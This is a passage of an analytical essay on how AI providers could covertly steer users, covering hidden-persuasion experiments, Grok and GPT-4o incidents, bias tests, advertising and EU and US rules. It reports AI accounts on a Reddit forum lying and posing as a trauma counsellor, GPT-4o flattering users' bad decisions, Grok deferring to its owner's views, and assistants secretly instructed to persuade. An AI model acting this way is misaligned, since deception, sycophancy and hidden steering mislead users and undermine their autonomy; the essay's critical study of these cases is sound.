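The open conversation's advantage may also shrink with time. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect of the hidden steering was so small, so we don't know how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect lasted. In the June 2026 experiments, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the same share lasted here, the effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, hardly more than the hidden steering achieved.

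People who heard more remarks did not appear to change their minds more. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the estimated effect was no larger. With effects this small, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

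### When people bring up the subject themselves

Velez and colleagues conclude that a provider would have to persuade openly to have much effect, but their own pilot gives some reason to doubt this. In July, they gave half of the pilot's 4,423 participants an assistant with a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health, and the other half an assistant instructed to be balanced. They then paid participants to discuss social media with their assigned assistant.

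Opinions in the first group ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media. This is about five times the effect of hidden steering on UBI and almost half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the end of September it was too small to detect. The comparison wasn't preregistered. The assistant never disclosed its aim in the pilot either, and the chief difference from the main experiment was that the conversations were actually about the subject. The researchers nevertheless consider the pilot closer to a test of open persuasion, because the payments guaranteed that people would discuss the subject.

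The pilot is also closer to what a provider might do. Its assistant had instructions not to bring up harms unprompted, to direct web searches towards evidence of benefits, and to cite the sources that supported them. People's views changed most on whether heavy use harms the young and whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. Belief that scientists agree was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower eight weeks after the first measurement. Selective answers can therefore change what people believe experts think, at least for a while.

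Linch describes a less ethical experiment with a similar lesson. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of human users did. They also lied freely, including by posing as a trauma counsellor. The posters had asked for counterarguments, so the AI already had their attention.

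Hidden steering therefore seems to be weak when the assistant has to work a subject into a conversation about something else, and stronger when the user has asked about it. This considerably limits a provider's influence in politics, since election questions make up only a small share of conversations outside the last days of a campaign. The limit is weaker for health, money and shopping, which people often ask assistants about.

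### What users noticed

The stealth group was somewhat more likely to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them. The difference was about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in eight moving up a point. They were also less willing, by a similar amount, to recommend the assistant or keep using it, which is a commercial drawback for a provider. Measured in standard deviations, the hidden instruction increased people's suspicion nearly four times as much as it changed their opinion of UBI.

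However, these findings are barely statistically significant, and the researchers added the questions late in the experiment. People in the stealth group also trusted the assistant as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. The message counts are not very informative, because participants were paid to use the assistant. The experiment could not show whether they would have left a free product they liked.

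Suspicion could also weaken the persuasion itself, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Participants in the eight-week experiment had some reason to be suspicious because the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information, whereas a provider's real users would get no such notice.

A provider could try to persuade people more by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but either would make the effort easier to notice. Arguing harder might also make the answers less appealing. To test this, Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from real stealth conversations and generated a second reply to each, using the instructions for open persuasion. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer rated the stealth reply higher in 67% of the pairs. The researchers also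 point out that hidden persuasion must appear in the assistant's replies, so regular audits could detect it.

### What a determined provider might do differently

The experiment made persuasion easier than usual in several ways. The researchers picked an issue that fits into many conversations and on which opinions are weakly held. They paid people to keep talking and changed the home screen to create more openings. They also chose models that had done well in tests. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Hidden steering would probably do worse on abortion or in a presidential race.

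On the other hand, the researchers told their assistant to be discreet, and they changed only its system prompt. A provider could also use post-training, which made a substantial difference in the *Science* experiments. The participants had known this assistant for a month, whereas many people have used ChatGPT for years, and trust may grow with time. (People who trusted the assistant more did show a somewhat larger effect, but the difference could be chance.)

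The main experiment tested only one method, inserting a sentence or two of argument. A provider could instead favour certain sources in its assistant's web searches, slant all the assistant's political answers slightly to one side, or have it decline to discuss one party's scandals. A broad slant would appear in every relevant answer without the provider having to find a reason to mention UBI, but auditors would have more chances to detect it. A refusal takes up no room in the conversation and contains no argument for the user to notice. The eight-week result provides little evidence about any of these methods, or about effects over several years.

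### Small effects in a close election

So far there is little sign of large-scale AI persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had such powerful technology, we should see it working, and we don't. Linch similarly gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the laboratory results. This argument is reasonable for campaigns, which want visible results, but weaker for providers, because a small and deliberately hidden tilt would leave few traces in public opinion.

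Velez and colleagues add that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Suppose ten million people vote on a ballot measure, a quarter of them use the same assistant, and half of those users, or 1.25 million people, disagree with the provider. If hidden steering changes the votes of 1% of them, 12,500 people switch sides and the margin moves by 25,000 votes, or a quarter of a percentage point. That could defeat a measure that would otherwise have passed 50.1% to 49.9%, but very few contests are that close.

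The calculation may overstate the provider's influence, since the true effect on votes could be zero. It assumes that about one user in a hundred can be persuaded to change sides, far fewer than the one in ten treated as naive in the earlier estimates based on Prat's formula. If the provider could get all 1.25 million to sit through an open argument, and the 21-point effect lasted until they voted, the margin would move by more than five percentage points. People's reluctance to discuss politics with a chatbot therefore does much to protect elections from this kind of influence.

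### Persuasion or agenda setting?

The eight-week experiment tested persuasion. The researchers measured whether people supported UBI, but not whether they had come to see poverty or automation as more urgent, or whether UBI came to mind when they thought about what to do about them. The assistant's remarks could have had these effects without changing anyone's support for UBI.

The design would also have hidden much of any agenda-setting effect, because everyone, including the control group, received a question about UBI in each weekly survey. People who had never heard of the policy soon learned of it, whatever their assistant mentioned. A provider's power to introduce an option, or to keep it out of sight, would be greatest among people with no other way of hearing about it.

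The experiment's best evidence about agenda setting comes from the changes to the home screen. Before the researchers added the news story and the suggested conversations, about 32 people a week encountered UBI for the first time. Afterwards, roughly four times as many did. All three groups got the new features at about the same time, so this comparison has no control group, and something else in the September news may have contributed. But the most likely explanation is that people talked more about the economy because the home screen suggested it.

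## Cases and documents: who has changed what assistants say, and under what rules

Velez and colleagues had to build their own assistant to test hidden steering, because outsiders can't reprogram ChatGPT or Grok. The companies that run those products have changed their assistants' answers several times, sometimes by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for how their assistants should handle politics, and governments have started to write rules for the companies.

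### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X. Velez and colleagues recount that users had asked about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. Users posted screenshots, and the replies stopped within about a day. xAI then announced that someone had altered the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person.

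Grok often described the claim as disputed, so it may not have persuaded many people. But it raised an issue nobody had asked about, which is a very clear example of agenda setting. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had often raised the same issue himself. The only public account of who made the change and why comes from xAI.

In February, users had also found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and the company removed the instruction. By xAI's account, in each case one person had been able to change what Grok told the public about politics. After the May incident, xAI promised to review prompt changes before they went live, monitor Grok's answers around the clock and publish its prompts.

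### Later changes to Grok's politics

Because xAI had published Grok's prompts, outsiders could see in early July 2025 that it had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line. Four days later, it gave a fuller explanation, saying that other wording, active for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremists. That wording told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. xAI had much less control over the effects of its instructions than over the instructions themselves.

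Grok 4 was released the next day. Users who asked for its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians could see it searching for Musk's posts before it answered. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and should find out what the company or Musk thought. On 15 July, xAI announced that it had instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis. If xAI's explanation is right, an assistant can lean towards its owner's views without anyone telling it to.

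Another exchange that month is better evidence of deliberate steering. After Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates, a favourite concern of his. The New York Times, which reported this in September 2025, also put 41 questions from a political survey to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Shifting Grok's politics as a whole was harder than changing a particular answer.

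### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the model praising bad business ideas and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI explained the change in unusual detail. It had added a reward in post-training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to release it.

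Nobody seems to have wanted this result, which came from an ordinary commercial decision to give users more of what they rated highly. That decision changed how one of the world's most widely used assistants responded to people's plans and beliefs.

### Election answers in 2026

Providers also announce some changes in advance. For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI and Anthropic both chose Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, as the source of their assistants' basic voting information.

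Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, described a banner that would send Claude's users to TurboVote, a voter information service. The company had also tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms, using more than 600 versions of about 200 questions. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. In October, Anthropic added state voting details and election results to Claude itself, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026).

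OpenAI also built Democracy Works' data into ChatGPT, along with live vote counts from the Associated Press, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). ChatGPT's answers link to official sources so that people can check the details.

This is a benign use of the power to choose sources, and probably an improvement, because assistants had often failed to send voters to official websites. But two competing assistants now depend on one organisation for the same facts. If Democracy Works listed a wrong deadline, a voter who checked Claude's answer against ChatGPT's might not discover the error, because both could repeat it.

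In a less noticeable change, ChatGPT began citing the Ballot Brief, the one-person election site, far less often. The Washington Post discovered this only because it repeated its audit.

### How many changes go unnoticed?

The table lists the five changes that companies reversed.

| Change | How people noticed | Time until the company reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores some criticism of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Users found the instruction | Soon after they reported it |
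| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | Users posted examples | About two days for a partial fix, four for a full one |
| Grok brings up South Africa, May 2025 | Its replies were public and off-topic | About a day |
| Grok posts antisemitic messages, July 2025 | Its posts were public | 16 hours |
| Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions, July 2025 | Users could see its searches | About six days |

These cases show that a provider, or even one of its employees, can change what an assistant says to millions of people within hours. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because the table leaves out any change that nobody noticed. Five known cases would imply about ten changes in total if outsiders notice half of them, and about a hundred if they notice one in twenty.

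The quick reversals are similarly hard to interpret. They show that companies respond to embarrassment, but all five changes were easy for users to notice, and a slightly warmer description of one party would not be. Grok may also appear so often partly because it answers publicly on X. Most conversations with ChatGPT and Claude are private, so people would take longer to notice the same mistake there.

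A provider could help measure the detection rate by agreeing with an independent body to make a few harmless changes in secret, such as listing one brand of pencil first. They could then count how many of these changes outside auditors found.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's main written commitment is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

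The rule most relevant to agenda setting is that the model should be objective unless someone asks it not to be. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side on request but should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The request has to be explicit. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) notes that the model should not adopt a viewpoint by guessing at the user's preferences. Assistants that followed this rule would not pander to simulated users the way auditors observed.

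OpenAI's commitments also cover omission. On its election page, the company says ChatGPT is designed not to "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints" in order to nudge people. It also wrote in the February 2025 version of the Spec that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", as quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*.

These are good rules, but they constrain other people more than they constrain OpenAI. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries by writing the Spec, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) points out that the Spec is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which developers and users can't override.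 OpenAI can rewrite those instructions whenever it likes. This is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's statement in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few".

The objectivity rule also has a gap, because developers are allowed to ask the model for a particular viewpoint. Someone using an industry group's chatbot could get slanted answers about regulation from an OpenAI model without seeing the instruction that produced them. OpenAI bans large-scale campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but an argument about regulation need not mention any of these.

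The revision also includes several new pages on context, such as past conversations and memories. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as telling the assistant to use this information where it helps, without overgeneralising, and to work it in silently or naturally where possible. This probably makes the assistant more pleasant, but it also makes it harder for users to tell which personal details shaped an answer.

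OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. An answer that breaks the rules may therefore result from a failure of training rather than bad faith, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 mostly describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and contains few absolute rules. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast with OpenAI's rule-based approach has widened since. Rules are easier to check than character traits. If OpenAI's model volunteers an opinion, a critic can cite the rule it violates, while Anthropic has more room to defend a disputed answer from Claude as a reasonable judgment.

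In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinions. Anthropic's reason is close to the central argument about providers, because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. If training instilled this reliably, Claude might resist an executive's order to favour a candidate. But Anthropic controls the training, so it could remove the safeguard first.

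Anthropic says it rewards Claude in post-training for answers that treat opposing political views with equal depth, then adds instructions on neutrality to the system prompt of its consumer app. Those instructions don't automatically apply to products that other businesses build on Claude, so people using those products may get somewhat different answers.

Anthropic is not politically neutral. Urfi (2026), in *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude*, contrasts its promise of unbiased election information with the considerable sums it has spent supporting candidates it likes. In February 2026, the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy. Anthropic described the donation as one way of "trying to raise the salience of this urgent policy debate", which is open agenda setting. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used Claude for the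 same purpose, but it and its competitors do have agendas.

### Companies' tests of their own neutrality

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test that gives a model prompts in pairs. One prompt might ask the model to argue for a Democratic policy, and the other to argue for the Republican alternative. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics. Another model reads both answers and judges whether they show the same depth and willingness to help. A long essay for one side and a single sentence for the other would score badly.

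| Model | Date of result | Share of pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

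Anthropic wrote the questions and, in 2025, used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade the answers, including those from its own models. To its credit, it published the questions and the method, ranked two competitors above itself, and checked the grader against GPT-5, which agreed on 92% of a sample of answers. Human raters agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

The October 2026 scores are harder to assess. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports finding no named grader for the scores and no count of the pairs behind them. The Stochastic Parrot, a website run largely by AI software, made its own 36 mirror-prompt pairs and used graders from other companies. These graders judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. The results are reassuring, but the test is too small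 to confirm the 99% score, because a model that was even-handed only 95% of the time would still pass all 36 pairs about one time in six.

A more basic problem is that the test can miss a political lean. Grok 4 scored 96%, yet The New York Times found that xAI had moved Grok's answers to the right on many questions, and the Swedish audit found Grok unusually conservative on migration. These findings are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favour one side when someone asks a neutral question.

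An auditor can learn even less about agenda setting from the test. An assistant would get full marks if it described the school bond and the case against it with equal care but didn't mention the cheaper alternative to either supporters or opponents. So would an assistant that treated Democrats and Republicans alike and ignored every other party. To find such omissions, an auditor would need to ask open questions and compare the answers with an outside list of issues and options, as Geiß did in Norway.

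OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An OpenAI model checks the answers for five faults: expressing political opinions as its own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's views, dismissing them, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models. Unlike Anthropic's test, this one penalises taking a side in answer to a neutral question.

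OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics. If 3.9% of conversations are political, as in Zu's data, and the same share applies to answers, 0.01% of all answers is about one in 400 political ones. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, 0.01% would be 1.8 million answers a week. The estimate depends on OpenAI's grader detecting bias accurately. On its page about the 2026 elections, the company calls itself a leader in such evaluations but gives no newer scores.

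Outsiders are beginning to examine these claims. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with the Foundation for American Innovation, the Collective Intelligence Project and The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

### Advertising

Perplexity began testing advertisements in its AI search product in 2024, and Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later. Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus now carry them too, according to Schneier on Security. OpenAI followed in early 2026, although Sam Altman had once called combining advertising with AI "unsettling". Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements.

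OpenAI has promised that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers. The company said it would label advertisements, keep them separate from the answer, and not show them near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also bans political advertisements. Keeping advertisements separate from the answer matters because the chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment influenced people mainly through what they said about the books, not the order in which they listed them.

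An outsider could test the promise by comparing recommendations before and during a campaign. Suppose a hotel chain appears in 40% of answers before it starts advertising and 46% afterwards, while similar chains that don't advertise go from 40% to 43%. The model may have started to name more hotels in general, which would explain three points of the advertiser's rise, so only the other three are suspicious. To distinguish that three-point difference from chance, an auditor would need roughly 4,300 independent answers in each of the four groups. A university or consumer organisation could afford this test, but an individual user could not notice so small a difference.

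Inspecting the system would be more direct. If the software that writes the answer receives no information about advertisers, it can't base its answer on who advertises. An inspector would also need to check post-training, since a company could reward answers that lead to more sales without giving the model a list of sponsors. Such a reward might favour conversations about shopping in general, which a comparison between advertisers and their rivals wouldn't detect.

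### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The language models agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma to avoid. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

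The White House budget office issued procurement rules that December. Agencies have to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and collect basic documents, including the company's usage policy and a summary of the model. They may also ask about training, system prompts and tests for bias. Under the order, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where other documents will do. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures.

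As written, this is fairly mild. It applies to government purchases, not to the public's use of ChatGPT, and a company can largely comply by disclosing how its model works. Disclosing system prompts would make some kinds of steering harder to hide, even if only the agencies received them.

However, a company that sells to both the government and the public probably will not want to maintain two versions of a model's politics. "Ideological" is also a vague word, and the officials who interpret it work for a president with strong views about which ideas qualify. A cautious company might make its answers about race or gender blander without receiving any complaints. Chinese providers seem to have responded similarly to much harsher rules, by blocking more than the law clearly required.

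It is hard to show that the order has changed any answers. Fortune described Anthropic as having to prove its neutrality after David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic published its even-handedness test four months after the order, but says it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Political pressure may therefore have affected what Anthropic published more than what Claude said. The pressure has continued, and Tech Policy Press described AI companies as on the defensive in 2026 over accusations of bias against conservatives.

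### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union has focused more on making companies examine and disclose what they do. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation.

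The threshold for designation under the DSA is 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that OpenAI had declared 159 million for ChatGPT's search function, about a third of the EU's population. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* says the Commission counts ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web. It adds that breaking the rules could cost OpenAI up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

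OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations ChatGPT faces under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will then have to assess the risks its service creates, reduce them and pay for independent audits.

Several of these duties bear directly on agenda setting. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the risks OpenAI must assess include harm to elections, civic debate and media pluralism, and argue that it should therefore examine how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites sources. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study these risks. The German-Swiss group AlgorithmWatch is already using this power to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.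 OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable record of its advertisements. An auditor could use it to find out which hotel chains to compare, and when.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. Many of its answers don't involve a web search, and the designation doesn't appear to separate the search function from the rest of the product. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers might get data on which newspapers ChatGPT cites but not on how it frames answers it gives without searching. A voter reading about a ballot measure would probably not notice whether ChatGPT had searched the web for its answer.

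### Do such rules move the power to the state?

A government can reduce a provider's freedom to steer people while increasing its own. This depends largely on whether officials can decide what counts as a good answer. If a rule requires assistants to be neutral, somebody has to define neutrality, and if a government department does so, it gains some of the influence the provider loses. The department may even gain more than one provider loses, since its definition would apply to every provider that wants the government's business, including rivals that previously leaned in different directions.

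Data access and public advertising records carry less of this risk. They let researchers discover a tilt without giving anybody the right to order a different one, and the same data could reveal a tilt towards the government. But the European law also requires OpenAI to reduce the risks it finds, and the Commission can fine it for doing too little. An official who disliked ChatGPT's coverage of an election could describe it as a risk to civic debate. Such abuse is possible, but courts, published decisions and the need to deal with 27 member states make it harder than it would be with an unwritten demand.

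Prat's argument about capture also applies to AI assistants, since the few companies that run the leading ones depend on governments for contracts and permission to operate. European law requires online services to publish how many formal orders they receive from national authorities, but nobody has to count informal requests, such as phone calls.

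## User pushback and competition between providers

A provider that steers its users risks losing them. For this risk to restrain the provider, users have to notice the steering, mind it, know of an alternative that doesn't steer them the same way, and switch. If half of those who reached each step completed it, about 6% would leave (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so it would lose 75 million, which would worry any company. If only one in five completed each step, it would lose fewer than 2 million, and its managers might not be able to tell that loss from ordinary turnover.

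Users can also complain without leaving. In 2025, xAI and OpenAI reversed their changes to Grok and GPT-4o within days, too soon for many customers to have switched providers. A few observant users or one journalist can start such a complaint on everyone's behalf, but only if they notice the change.

### What users notice by themselves

Most people seem to miss steering they aren't looking for. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, only 22% of people who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias. Velez and colleagues found only slightly more suspicion among people whose assistant had a hidden purpose for eight weeks.

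People may notice more when researchers ask them to look. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises a study by Westwood and others in which people evaluated answers from various models. Participants saw a leftward slant in many of the answers and preferred more neutral ones. But they were reading political answers and had a reason to judge them, unlike someone asking about a mortgage.

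A change of tone may be the hardest kind of steering to notice. *Playing with the dials of belief* imagines a provider that makes its assistant more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. The assistant might calm people who were angry about policing, so that they thought about the issue less, but do nothing to calm people who were angry about taxes. Each user would see only a kind reply. The paper also points out that outsiders know little about how providers choose such settings or how often they change them.

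### Warnings and accusations

A warning can make users suspicious of an assistant when they otherwise wouldn't be. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. All participants talked to an assistant instructed to change their minds. Some first read that language models can make honest mistakes but can also "have motives beyond just providing accurate information", and may emphasise one side of an issue. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 and 15 political questions.

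The warning roughly halved the change in people's opinions. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the assistant would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI in general, so displaying one would not necessarily drive away a provider's customers.

"About half" is a rough figure. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved by about 8 points, and the warning reduced that by about 2, which is closer to a quarter. Orchinik and Rand got their 48% by calculating a percentage for each topic and giving more weight to the more precise results. A quarter may be too low, though, because the assistant usually argued against people's starting views, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. If some of the 8 points came from this drift, the warning removed a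 larger share of the real persuasion. By any of these calculations, a good deal of persuasion probably remained.

Accusing an assistant of political bias also makes it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a notice saying that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief fell by 1.20 points among people who read no notice and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who read the strongest notice. People who read the strongest notice also wrote more and argued back more.

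The same experiment included a general notice about bias, which had no effect. This seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's result, but the wording may explain the difference. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), a preprint of the study, includes the full text of the notices. The ineffective one described AI systems as possibly biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Readers could take that as a comment about honest mistakes, whereas Orchinik and Rand warned them that a model might be trying to manipulate them. If the wording does explain the difference, the familiar notice under a chat window that the assistant can make mistakes offers little protection against steering.

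Users' suspicion is also a poor indicator of which assistants are untrustworthy. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Democrats who read that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans who read that it leaned left became more likely to see a bias against their own side. The researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful, so the extra resistance mostly kept people from correcting their mistakes. A politician's attack could reduce the influence of a provider whose assistant is honest, while a provider that quietly steered users could keep its influence if nobody accused it.

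### Minding, and going along anyway

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied whether people object in principle to political persuasion by AI. They asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The campaign would use either a person or a chatbot to contact them, and would aim either to inform or to persuade them.

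People in both countries rated contact by a chatbot about 0.6 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale than contact by a person. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it. Contact intended to persuade was about as unpopular, and people saw it as a much greater threat to their freedom. But they were just as willing to take part when the campaign used a chatbot, so people can disapprove of a practice and still go along with it.

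These people were judging a description of a stranger's campaign. They might be more forgiving of an assistant they have relied on for years, or feel more betrayed by it. The description also told them that a chatbot would contact them and why, whereas a provider that steered its users would be unlikely to disclose it.

Some users act on their objections. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention "QuitGPT", a campaign among left-wing organisers to get people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions in response to political donations by AI companies and their executives. Donations are public, which makes them much easier to organise against than bias in private answers.

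### Why warnings may fail against writing suggestions

In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and others, people's opinions shifted towards the tool's position even when the researchers had warned them that it was biased. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a reason. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, and those ideas affected what felt natural to write next.

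Suppose someone is writing about a school bond, and the assistant suggests points about leaking roofs, crowded classrooms and house prices, but doesn't mention the cost of the debt. A writer who has been warned about bias checks each point more carefully and finds it true and reasonable. These checks don't reveal the bias, because it lies in leaving out the cost.

An open argument may be easier to resist because it gives people a claim to dispute, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did. This is unproven, because the two kinds of experiment also differed in their topics, models and warnings. A better test would give people the same warning before an open argument and before slanted suggestions on the same subject.

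*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the opinions built into language models need to be monitored and engineered more carefully. Providers and auditors could do this without relying on users to notice those opinions.

### Using several assistants

People who use a second assistant can more easily notice bias in the first and leave it. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 adult American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Zou works at Profound, a company that helps brands track how they appear in AI answers. The table shows the six most widely used assistants in the survey.

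| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% |
| Meta AI | 21% | 1% |
| Grok | 20% | 2% |

Counting two smaller products, the average person had used nearly three assistants in the past month. Using several assistants is called multi-homing. But only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task, and even they may not have been getting second opinions. Someone who uses Claude for programming and ChatGPT for medical questions gets health advice from only one assistant, though they already have an account with Claude if ChatGPT annoys them.

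People may be less likely to use several assistants for personal matters. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that 28.8% of 354 people who got emotional support from chatbots used more than one for it. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them gives only weak evidence.

In Zou's survey, 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more, but far more people used ChatGPT as their main assistant. The survey asked about general trustworthiness, not freedom from political bias, and the people who ranked both may not be typical. Still, a leading provider could probably lose some trust without losing its lead in users.

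A trustworthy rival may also struggle to win the trust of people who have never tried it. Of the people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may have led those users to trust it, or they may have chosen it because they already did.

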